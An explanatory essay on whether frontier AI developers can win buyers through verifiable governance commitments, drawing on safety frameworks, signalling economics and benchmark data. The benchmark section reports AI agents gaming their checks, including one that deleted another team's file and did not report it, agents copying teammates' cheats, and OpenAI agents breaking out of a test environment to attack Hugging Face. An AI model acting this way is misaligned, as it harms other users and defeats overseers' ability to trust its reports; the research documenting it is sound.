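# Can AI firms compete on verifiable governance commitments?

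## What would it mean for AI companies to compete on governance?

The few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are usually called frontier developers. They sell access to their models to the public and to other businesses. Since 2023, most have also made public promises about how they will test their models, protect them from theft and decide when to release them.

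Suppose a hospital group is choosing between two AI models that summarise patient records equally well and cost the same. One developer let outside reviewers examine how it tests for dangerous behaviour, and they published their findings. The other only says on its website that it takes safety seriously. The first developer earns a trust premium if buyers choose it more often, or pay more for its model, because they believe its promises. Otherwise, the review is an expense that its rival doesn't have.

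The example assumes convergence, in which rival companies' models become more similar in performance. As long as one model is plainly better at summarising records, the hospital will probably buy it with little regard for governance.

A governance commitment is a company's public promise about how it will develop, test, secure, release or oversee its AI systems. A verifiable commitment is specific enough that an outsider with defined access could determine whether the company kept it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar idea, verifiable claims, as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear". The definition includes access because some promises can't be checked from public information. Anyone can look online to see whether a company published a safety report, but confirming that the tests in the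 report took place requires access to internal records.

Buyers need that outsider because they learn little about a product's governance by using it. After a year, the hospital knows how well the model summarises but not how carefully the developer looked for rare dangers. Careful testing is therefore a credence quality, one that buyers cannot judge even after using the product. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares AI customers to airline passengers, who cannot evaluate aviation software themselves.

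### Five kinds of commitment

Companies promise quite different things under the heading of governance, and the differences affect how easily anyone can catch them out.

- Disclosure is a promise to publish something. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company undertakes to issue a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version.
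- Procedure is a promise to carry out certain steps, usually tests before release. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House internal and external security testing of their systems before releasing them. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out a limit in the accompanying document: where the commitments mention particular systems, they mean models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". A model that merely matched the best ones already on sale fell outside those words.
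- Restraint is a promise not to do something. Meta has pledged to stop developing a model if it reaches the company's "critical" risk threshold and Meta cannot reduce the danger, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research group that tests models for dangerous capabilities.
- Structure concerns who controls the company. Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, before it changes the company's scaling policy, and the trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers.
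- Societal impact covers a company's effect on people beyond its customers. The seven companies of 2023 also promised to give priority to research on AI's risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy, in the fact sheet that AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* reproduces.

Disclosure is the easiest of these to check, at least on the surface, since anyone can see when a report is missing. A promise of restraint may go untested for years because it applies only once a model crosses the threshold, and the company itself usually decides whether that has happened. Many promises combine more than one kind of commitment. For example, OpenAI has committed to hold back any model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, which requires a test and, if the test goes badly, restraint.

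Some sentences in these policies only look like commitments. xAI's framework sets out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so nothing xAI does could break that promise. Anthropic attaches a roadmap of safety goals to its policy and says they "are not hard commitments", but it does commit to reporting whether it met them.

### Turning a vague promise into one that an outsider could check

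The example below starts with the promise "We test our models thoroughly" and adds one element at a time. It addresses help with biological weapons, one of the risks that published policies most often cover. The figures are illustrative.

| Element added | Wording | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| None | "We test our models thoroughly." | Run one test or a thousand, and keep the promise either way |
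| Test | "We run a trial in which 200 people without biology training plan a laboratory task, half of them with the model's help." | Ignore the result |
| Threshold | "We treat the model as dangerous if the helped group succeeds at least 10 percentage points more often." | Run the trial after release |
| Date | "We finish the trial, on the version we intend to sell, 30 days before release." | Misreport the scores |
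| Evidence | "We keep the task list, every score and a record of the model version." | Show them to nobody |
| Checker | "An outside laboratory with no financial interest in us inspects this evidence and publishes its findings without our approval." | Fail the test and release the model anyway |
| Consequence | "We hold back a dangerous model until the laboratory confirms that our safeguards work. If we break this promise, business customers may cancel and reclaim a year's fees." | Choose an easy test |

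Published policies contain only some of these elements. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk names a baseline, the tools available in 2021, but it depends on whether the model gives novices "meaningful" help beyond that baseline, and two honest reviewers could disagree about what is meaningful. Anthropic's policy is fairly exact about the checker. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, they receive a nearly complete copy of the risk report, and they can publish their concerns if they protect confidential information. But the policy requires a full outside review only when the trust asks for one or when a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research. The consequence for a breach is weaker still. If the company confirms a breach that materially affects safety, it will tell its board and "may" tell the public.

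The problem in the last cell of the table is the hardest to fix. A company can promise to run a test that no model would fail, and outsiders can verify that it kept the promise. Even a demanding test does not always give a clear answer. After two and a half years of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are out by the time such trials finish. An outsider could have confirmed every step of that work without learning whether the model was dangerous.

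### Where the idea came from

Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that if the first company to market gains a lasting advantage, competition will push each company to take less care than it would like, because careful development takes time and money. They acknowledged that this advantage might not exist, in which case the pressure would be weaker.

A year later Brundage and colleagues, 59 authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, asked for more than good intentions. Over 80 AI organisations had by then published ethics principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether anyone followed them, and critics had begun to speak of "ethics washing". The group observed that air travellers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around it, not because of its publicity about safety. They proposed third-party auditing among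 other remedies, but recommended only a task force to study how to conduct such audits and who would pay for them.

Anthropic turned the idea into a business strategy. Its *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) announced that the company planned to make "externally legible commitments" to build models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy followed in September. This was the first safety framework, a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its models. It centered on if-then promises to have stricter safeguards in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Anthropic hoped that rivals would feel pressed to match the policy, a process it calls a race to the top.

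Governments were pushing in the same direction. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the White House commitments, as EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) records. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by early 2025. The UK government announced that, in extreme cases, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

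By December 2025 the number of Seoul signatories had grown to twenty, and METR counted twelve companies with a published framework. All twelve described safeguards for models in use, but only eight made the most demanding commitment, which was to state conditions under which they would halt development. California's Senate Bill 53 now makes some of these commitments mandatory by requiring large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

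Companies have kept changing their voluntary commitments, and not always to make them stricter. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to keep its own models' risks at an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals did. *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations by Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Later that month, six companies signed the White House accord, which adds outside audits and board oversight.

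### Who could reward a commitment

A promise can pay for itself through several groups of people, and they want different things from it.

Consumers could switch to the company they trust more, but talking to them about safety may backfire. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, recalls that by the 1930s airlines avoided even pictures of mountains and night flights in their advertising because these made people think of crashes. She argues that Anthropic's warnings reassure engineers, investors and corporate buyers but alarm everyone else.

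Business buyers have a more direct motive, because they often bear the losses from a model's mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes this mathematically, with one AI provider selling to several competing firms. For example, if a travel agency's chatbot sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations, the agency's reputation suffers, so a safer model is worth more to it. The provider can recover only part of that value through the fee it negotiates, so it may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. The analysis covers everyday errors like this but not catastrophes.

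Insurers could charge careful developers less or refuse to cover careless ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes that governments require insurance against catastrophic risks so that insurers would enforce minimum safeguards. Investors might accept a lower return from a company less likely to cause a disaster, although the same paper notes that AI start-ups are losing money fast and that their owners probably worry about survival first. Workers can leave a company or decline to join it. Governments can reward a company by buying from it or letting it operate with fewer restrictions.

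### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who favour competition on governance often fail to distinguish three claims: that governance affects sales, that competition improves governance, and that better governance makes AI safer. Each could be true while the others are false.

The contracts that companies win and lose would show whether customers reward good governance. Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, credits the company's focus on safety with helping it win over big business. Even if that is right, customers may be paying for a reputation they have never checked, which would reward the company with the most persuasive story.

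The evidence for the second is how rivals behave. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei, the company's chief executive, was asked whether its mission was just marketing. He replied that other companies had followed its scaling policy within months. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did, but *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta took 17 months. That puts Meta's framework in early 2025, just when the Seoul deadline fell, so a promise to governments explains the timing at least as well as competition does. And companies can copy one another without customers asking for it, perhaps to satisfy their staff or to head off regulation. Rivalry can also lower standards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one company weakens its standards, the market gives the rest a reason to follow.

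The third claim is about harm, which sales figures measure poorly. Amodei told the same audience that Anthropic had held back its first model for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, partly because it was unsure how safe the model was. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". If he is right, a decision in favour of safety lost the company business. One company's care also doesn't restrain a careless rival, and Anthropic itself warns that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

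AI products can also harm people who never bought them. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who chose it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that produce fake intimate images, where the victims suffer harm that the product's price does not reflect. A hospital comparing two record-summarising models has little commercial reason to ask about such harms, and a developer that writes its commitments to win the hospital's business has little reason to cover them.

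## Are rival AI models now similar enough for governance to decide a sale?

Governance could decide the hospital's choice only because both models did its work equally well. In November 2026 the two strongest public models were about equally capable. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many standard tests into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its newsletter of 11 November, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, placed the two models roughly level at the top of the index.

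Neither company had been ahead for long. The table combines Epoch's scores with the models' release dates. The September release dates come from Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), a French comparison.

| Model in the lead | Released | What ended the lead | Days alone in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | GPT-6 Astra passed it | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Claude Fable 5.2 passed it | 67 |
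| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | GPT-6.2 Astra drew level | 8 |

Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra's 169 by five points, or about four months of progress at that pace, and OpenAI closed the gap in eight days. Smaller margins mean very little, because Epoch's figure for a single model can change by more than the gap between rivals. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had earlier put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164, a gap of two points, and Epoch's figure for GPT-6 Astra later rose by three.

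The companies are tied in the sense that they keep overtaking each other, and how much the tie matters to a buyer depends on the contract. A hospital that signs for three years should care little about who is ahead this month. A software firm that can switch models tomorrow can always use whichever one is ahead, so for that firm the models are equal only on some days.

### Equal scores, different work

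An overall score can also hide differences that matter to a particular buyer. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the full index, but Lee found that it trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The pattern seems to have continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first across 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law, but judged it bad at software engineering. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that when Epoch tried the September models on its own staff's work, both met 65% of the requirements but failed in different ways. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a faulty setting and presented the resulting errors as a discovery, while Fable 5.1 designed a chart too cluttered to read.

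Some ties between models result from the tests themselves. Le Recul reported that many comparisons showed Anthropic winning 66 to 61 on an outdated version of a widely used independent index, while both models scored 53 on the current version. Scores on other tests are already near the maximum. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, according to the newsletter Latent Space, so no later model can beat it by much. Cheating also distorts scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reported that 22 models tested on hacking exercises by the security firm Dreadnode passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

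None of this matters to many buyers, because they need a model that is good enough rather than the best. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its trial once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, wrote that Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, for most everyday purposes. Models therefore converge on some tasks before others. Several suppliers may offer models that summarise patient records adequately long before several offer models that can plan research. Hong found that none of six leading models met Epoch's standard for an employee.

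Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, increase the number of adequate suppliers. In March, Grogan (2026) argued in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that they had already matched commercial models for most tasks, and that profits would move to the companies building products on top of them. That overstates their ability on difficult work, where the best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, remain some months behind. In December, The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reported that Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Opus 5.5. But Ergo did so at a tenth of the cost, so a buyer with easy tasks may prefer it.

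Costs are also falling for top models. Epoch estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year, so a $1 task would cost about 8 cents a year later. In November, the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, then less than three months old, at about 15% of the cost per task.

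### What companies do when their products become alike

In Joseph Bertrand's 1883 model, the simplest economic model of price competition, buyers see no difference between two products and take the cheaper one. Suppose a batch of work costs each of two AI developers $4 to run, and both charge $10. If one cuts its price to $9, it wins every customer until the other drops to $8, and both have reason to keep cutting until the price is close to $4. That leaves almost nothing to pay for training the next model or for an outside review of the current one. A developer that added 20 cents to cover its reviews would lose every buyer who thought them worth less than that.

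Companies with similar products escape price competition by differing in some way that buyers value and can observe. A hospital can compare prices and time a model's answers, but governance is a credence quality, meaning that buyers can't easily judge it even after purchase. This makes it harder to compete on.

The companies' own advertising fits the theory fairly well. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) promoted a lower price and up to 30% more speed alongside the model's abilities. OpenAI told customers that GPT-6 Astra needed about 47% less time per task than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulations of office work on a computer. It also advertised that, in its own comparison, Astra "causes fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier models tested", meaning fewer results that the user did not intend. Evidently OpenAI thinks some customers care about conduct.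 Even price is hard to compare. Le Recul found that the September rivals charged the same per token, the small unit of text by which developers bill, but the same task cost twice as much on one as on the other.

Even when rival models are equally good, a discount or the cost of switching can outweigh a governance commitment. Suppose developers A and B each offer a hospital an equally good model for $1,000,000 a year, and A's comes with an outside review that the hospital values at $30,000 a year. A hospital choosing for the first time would pick A, unless B offered a 5% discount, worth $50,000 a year. Even without a discount, B would keep a hospital that already uses its model if reconnecting software and retraining staff cost $200,000, or $50,000 a year over a four-year contract. If the hospital only half believed the review and so valued it at $15,000 a year, a 2% discount, worth $20,000,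 would be enough to outweigh it.

Even when two models perform equally well, a buyer may prefer the one with weaker governance because it is cheaper, faster or saves them the trouble of switching. Governance decides the sale only when its value to the buyer, discounted for doubt about the commitments, exceeds those advantages. Estimating how much customers would pay for it requires evidence from their actual choices.

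### Competing for the next lead

A serious objection to treating today's tie as good news for governance is that it may make companies rush their next models. The closer the race, the more often a single round of safety tests determines which company is ahead. A developer with a four-month lead can spend six more weeks on testing and still be first. But if Anthropic had spent two more weeks testing Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra would have come out before it.

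The same dates also support a more hopeful reading. Askell and colleagues expected competition to make companies less careful where the first to market gains a lasting advantage, and an eight-day lead seems hardly worth a risk. But if the customers who arrive during those days build their software around the new model and stay with it, even a short lead has a lasting effect. The switching costs that protect B from a better-governed rival therefore also increase the reward for rushing. A company may also believe that AI will soon speed up its own research so much that one of the coming leads becomes permanent. It would then race hard however brief the last few leads had been. Formal models of such races make these assumptions explicit, but the release dates alone are not enough to determine which reading is right.

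### Equally capable models can behave differently

If buyers cannot observe governance, they may still be able to see how models behave. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and includes reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) passes the check on its work without doing the work properly.

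The test puts each of 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Agents can cheat by tampering with the scoring, by reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or by crossing a boundary they should respect. In one scenario, the user asked an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs with cheating in each scenario, then averages the 25 shares.

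| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
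| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The two models that tied on Epoch's index cheated in 0.8% and 4.1% of runs. That is a fivefold difference, but it rests on few runs. If each scenario ran five times, 0.8% would mean one cheat in 125 runs. The statistical range for Opus 5.5, which has the same rate as Fable 5.2, is 1.2% to 7.8%. A buyer can be confident that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than Grok 4.7 in these scenarios, but much less confident about the order of the top few models.

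The average also doesn't show where the cheating happened. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never elsewhere gets the same 4% as a model that cheats in one run out of five in each of five scenarios. The first model might be safe for a hospital that never gives it that kind of task. The rate doesn't reflect harm either, since a run with a trivial shortcut counts as much as one with a deleted file.

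Rankings differ between tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best against attacks that hide malicious instructions in the material a model reads, with 2.3% of attacks succeeding, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The two leading companies swapped places when UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating by older models during hacking exercises. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report, gave cheating rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models and 7.8% and 9.1% for two from Anthropic. These are minimum figures because the institute's automated monitor may have missed some cases. Such tests generally have trouble detecting cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warned that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable,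 and planted recognisable opportunities to cheat so that a program could count the cheating.

A customer's own setup also affects how much a model cheats. In Dreadnode's study, strict instructions cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated in teams. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. A business that runs agents in teams could therefore see much more cheating than a model's published rate suggests.

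### Behaviour is easier to compare than governance

Despite these faults, the tracker gives buyers an outside measurement of rival products on the same scale, which company policies don't. Gray Swan can test any model on public sale without seeing the developer's records. It keeps its test questions private so developers cannot train on them, and it can repeat the test on each new release. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. Its co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in safety, InternetUA reported.

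Such a race would be about models rather than company governance. Google DeepMind has one safety framework, yet its models range from 8.0% to 62.8% in the table. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Each rate describes a particular release, while a promise about security or oversight covers everything the company does, including work on models that outsiders can't test.

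A model's good test results don't establish that its developer is well governed. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed testing environment during a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Faisal recounted. Five months later, OpenAI had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's table. Better training may well explain the low rates, but a hospital that wants to know whether OpenAI now contains its experiments properly would have to ask about the company's staff, procedures and security.

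## When does a commitment carry information, and when is it marketing?

A hospital that asks whether OpenAI now contains its experiments properly will mostly get promises. A promise carries information if a careful company is more likely to make it than a careless one. "We take safety seriously" doesn't meet that standard, because a company can say it just as easily whether or not it is true. Economists call such statements cheap talk.

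Economists worked out most of the relevant theory between 1970 and 1981, using examples such as used cars, repairs and job applicants. George Akerlof and Michael Spence shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics for part of this work (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001).

For example, suppose buyers can't tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, but will pay either a $5 million premium if they believe its promise to test its models for dangerous abilities. Keeping the promise costs the careful developer $2 million, because it already has the staff and routines. It costs the careless developer $10 million, because it would have to start from scratch and delay its products.

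### Good products can disappear when buyers can't see quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, asked what happens when sellers know the quality of a used car and buyers don't. In his example, scaled up to dollars, owners' valuations of their cars are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. If everyone could see quality, every car could be sold at a price that suited both sides.

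But buyers know only the average quality. At a price of $1,000, owners offer just the cars they value at less than $1,000. Those cars are worth $500 to their owners on average, and so $750 to a buyer, who won't pay $1,000. At $600, the average car on offer is worth $450 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every other price, so no cars sell. Akerlof counted this lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose.

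Unchecked promises can collapse in the same way. If buyers think that half of the developers making the promise keep it, they will pay a premium of 2.5 instead of 5. Keeping the promise costs a careful developer 2, so it gains only 0.5. If buyers think that fewer than 40% keep it, the premium falls below 2 and the careful developer loses money.

Akerlof assumed that sellers know what they are selling. AI developers know more than their customers, but they may not know whether a model is dangerous, as Anthropic found when its biology tests gave ambiguous results. A developer can therefore sincerely promise that a model is safe and be wrong.

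He also described several remedies. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, a licence certifies a minimum level of skill, and a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying that brand again. Brand names should work well for AI, where the sellers are few and famous, but only if customers can find out when they have been let down.

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, studied credence goods, which customers can't fully judge even after using them. Dulleck and colleagues, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish these from goods buyers can judge by inspecting them, such as clothes, and goods they can judge by using them, such as wine. Car repair is the standard example of a credence good. The mechanic both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair, and a driver whose car now runs well can't tell whether it needed the new part.

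Like a mechanic who inspects a car and then decides what to repair, frontier developers decide which dangers to test for, judge the results and choose the safeguards. A driver who doubts the mechanic can go to a second garage, but a hospital using a developer's model can't have another laboratory examine the training records unless the developer agrees to release them.

### Signals that a careless company can't afford

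Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how a good seller can stand out. In his model, employers can't see an applicant's ability, but they can see the applicant's education. A more able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one 1. Each unit of education costs the more able worker 0.5 and the less able worker 1.

Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The more able worker spends 0.75 on education to earn an extra 1, but the less able worker would have to spend 1.5 and so chooses not to. Education then reveals ability even if it teaches nothing useful.

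LSE's *Signaling and Screening* (2009) points out that any requirement between 1 and 2 units would separate the workers, so there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Some are wasteful, because employers who demand 1.9 units learn no more than those who demand 1.1. Similarly, AI buyers could come to expect expensive reviews that reveal no more than cheap ones.

A commitment signals that a developer is careful only if keeping it is less of a burden for a careful developer than for a careless one. The promise in the example meets this condition, since keeping it leaves the careful developer better off by 3 and the careless one worse off by 5. An auditor's fee alone does not, because a rich careless company can pay it more easily than a poor careful one. Hiring an auditor therefore distinguishes the two only if the careless company has more to fix beforehand or more to fear from the findings.

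In Spence's model, employers also see the education before they pay for it. A developer that publishes a finished outside review is much like a graduate with a degree. Most governance commitments, though, are promises about what a developer will do later. If nobody checks, the careless developer can make the promise, skip the tests and still collect 5.

Now suppose a checker detects a broken promise with probability q, and the company then loses L in departing customers, refunds and fines. The careless developer gains 5 − qL on average by breaking the promise, so it loses money by cheating only if qL exceeds 5. That requires L to exceed 25 when q is 0.2, but only 6.25 when q is 0.8.

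The careful developer also has an incentive to break its promise, since it gains 3 by keeping it but would gain 5 by breaking it unnoticed. If it cares only about money, it keeps the promise only when qL exceeds 2.

| Expected loss from cheating (qL) | What the careful developer does | What the careless developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Promises and cheats | Promises and cheats |
| Between 2 and 5 | Promises and keeps its word | Promises and cheats |
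| Above 5 | Promises and keeps its word | Makes no promise |

Buyers can use the promise to tell the developers apart only in the last row. In the middle row, checking does some good because it keeps the careful developer honest, but both developers still make the same promise.

Improving weak checks is better than trying to make up for them with a larger penalty, at least for companies that mean what they say. Checkers make mistakes, and a larger penalty increases the harm from a false accusation. Suppose they wrongly accuse the careful developer 10% of the time. If the penalty L is 25, the developer loses 2.5 on average to false accusations, which is most of its gain of 3. If L is 6.25, it loses about 0.6.

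*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two further ways costly signals can fail. The paper is about how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but both problems also apply to companies.

The gain from breaking a promise can grow. If skipping the tests let a developer win a race worth 50, the loss if caught, L, would have to exceed 62.5 to deter it, even with the chance of being caught, q, at 0.8. Whoever made the promise can also change. In Spence's model a worker's ability is fixed, but a company can replace its chief executive or run short of money, and last year's costly signal is then weak evidence of what it will do next year.

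### When silence is bad news

A company can also avoid the problem by saying nothing. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why buyers should be suspicious of silence. Suppose an outside laboratory gives five developers scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, and lets each decide whether to publish its score.

If all five developers stay silent, buyers assume that each has the average score of 70, so the developers with 90 and 80 publish. The remaining three average 60, so the one with 70 publishes. That leaves an average of 55, so the developer with 60 publishes too. Only the worst developer stays silent, and buyers can infer that it has the lowest score. Lecture notes from MIT call this result roughly the inverse of Akerlof's, because sellers of good products disclose their quality and the market doesn't collapse.

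A commitment carries information only under favourable conditions. Buyers must be able to verify the information at no cost, as Jin and Leslie (2003) note in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. Buyers must also know that the company has a score and notice when the company hasn't published it.

An AI developer that doesn't publish a test result may never have run the test. It may also withhold results on biological weapons because they would help an attacker, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that is the real reason or the results are embarrassing. Developers also run different tests, so a buyer such as a hospital may not realise that a result is missing. Anthropic's promise to disclose the existence of every redaction helps a little, because readers can see where the company withheld information.

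### A five-part test

The example suggests five questions to ask about any commitment.

1. Is it specific? If nobody can say what would count as a breach, q is zero.
2. Does it cost a careless company more to keep? A promise that costs every company the same can still improve their conduct, but it doesn't show buyers which company is careful.
3. Can someone independent observe whether the company kept it? The better their view, the higher q is.
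4. Does the company lose something if it breaks the promise? This is L, and legal penalties are one possible source of it.
5. Is the company unable to rewrite it quietly? Otherwise it can collect the premium and change the wording before anyone catches a breach.

The table applies the test to Anthropic's promise of regular risk reports and to seven companies' 2023 promise to the White House to prioritize research on AI's risks to society.

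| Part of the test | Anthropic's regular risk reports | The 2023 promise on research |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Yes. Anyone can count the months. | No. Almost any research programme could count as a priority. |
| Costs a careless company more | Partly. Writing a report is cheap, but a company with thin testing has to admit it, redact it or lie. | No. A careless company can fund a small team and announce it. |
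| Independent observer | Yes for the date. For the contents, the policy requires a full outside review only in some cases. | No. Outsiders can't see how a company ranks its projects. |
| Consequence | Weak. The company doesn't have to tell the public about a breach. | None beyond criticism. |
| No quiet rewriting | Partly. The versions have numbers and the board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company can still change the policy. | Hardly matters. The wording is so loose that no company needs to change it. |

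Even the stronger commitment passes only part of the test. It is most convincing about the date, because everyone would notice a missing report. That puts q close to 1, so a loss only slightly above 5 would deter a breach. If a report arrived on time but left out a worrying result, the omission would be much harder to catch, so the loss would have to be several times larger to deter it.

A commitment carries information if a careless rival couldn't advertise the same commitment at the same cost. Even a company that keeps its promises has to advertise them, since buyers won't pay a premium for a promise they have never heard of.

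OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra's good conduct on the basis of its own comparison, so buyers had little reason to believe the claim, even if it was true. The advertising became more believable once Gray Swan found that the next version cheated less than its rivals, because OpenAI didn't control that evidence.

### Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera film of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began to issue a grade card after each hygiene inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but now diners could see the result in the window.

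Jin and Leslie used this change to measure the effect of publishing the grades. They combined inspection results and sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants between 1996 and 1998. Before the cards, a restaurant's sales did not respond to changes in its score. Once restaurants had to display the cards, sales rose by 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For an average restaurant, the gain from an A was nearly $15,000 a year.

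Average inspection scores also rose by 5.3%, but some of the increase probably came from lenient grading. After the cards were introduced, a suspicious number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably overlooking a violation to give an A to restaurants that had just missed one. An earlier change to the scoring criteria, in July 1997, had an even larger effect, raising the average by about 8 points, presumably without any improvement in hygiene.

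Jin and Leslie also estimated that compulsory cards cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%, compared with the rest of California. This became their most influential result. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified debates over adopting restaurant grades and found that officials or commentators cited the result in 61% of them.

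Ho and colleagues instead attributed the fall to the end of a salmonella outbreak, one of the largest in the state's history, which had struck Southern California in the mid-1990s. Investigators linked the outbreak to contaminated eggs, and it was dying down when the cards arrived. In 1998 reported salmonella cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When the researchers applied the original method to other southern counties, as if those had introduced cards in 1998, they found the same apparent effect.

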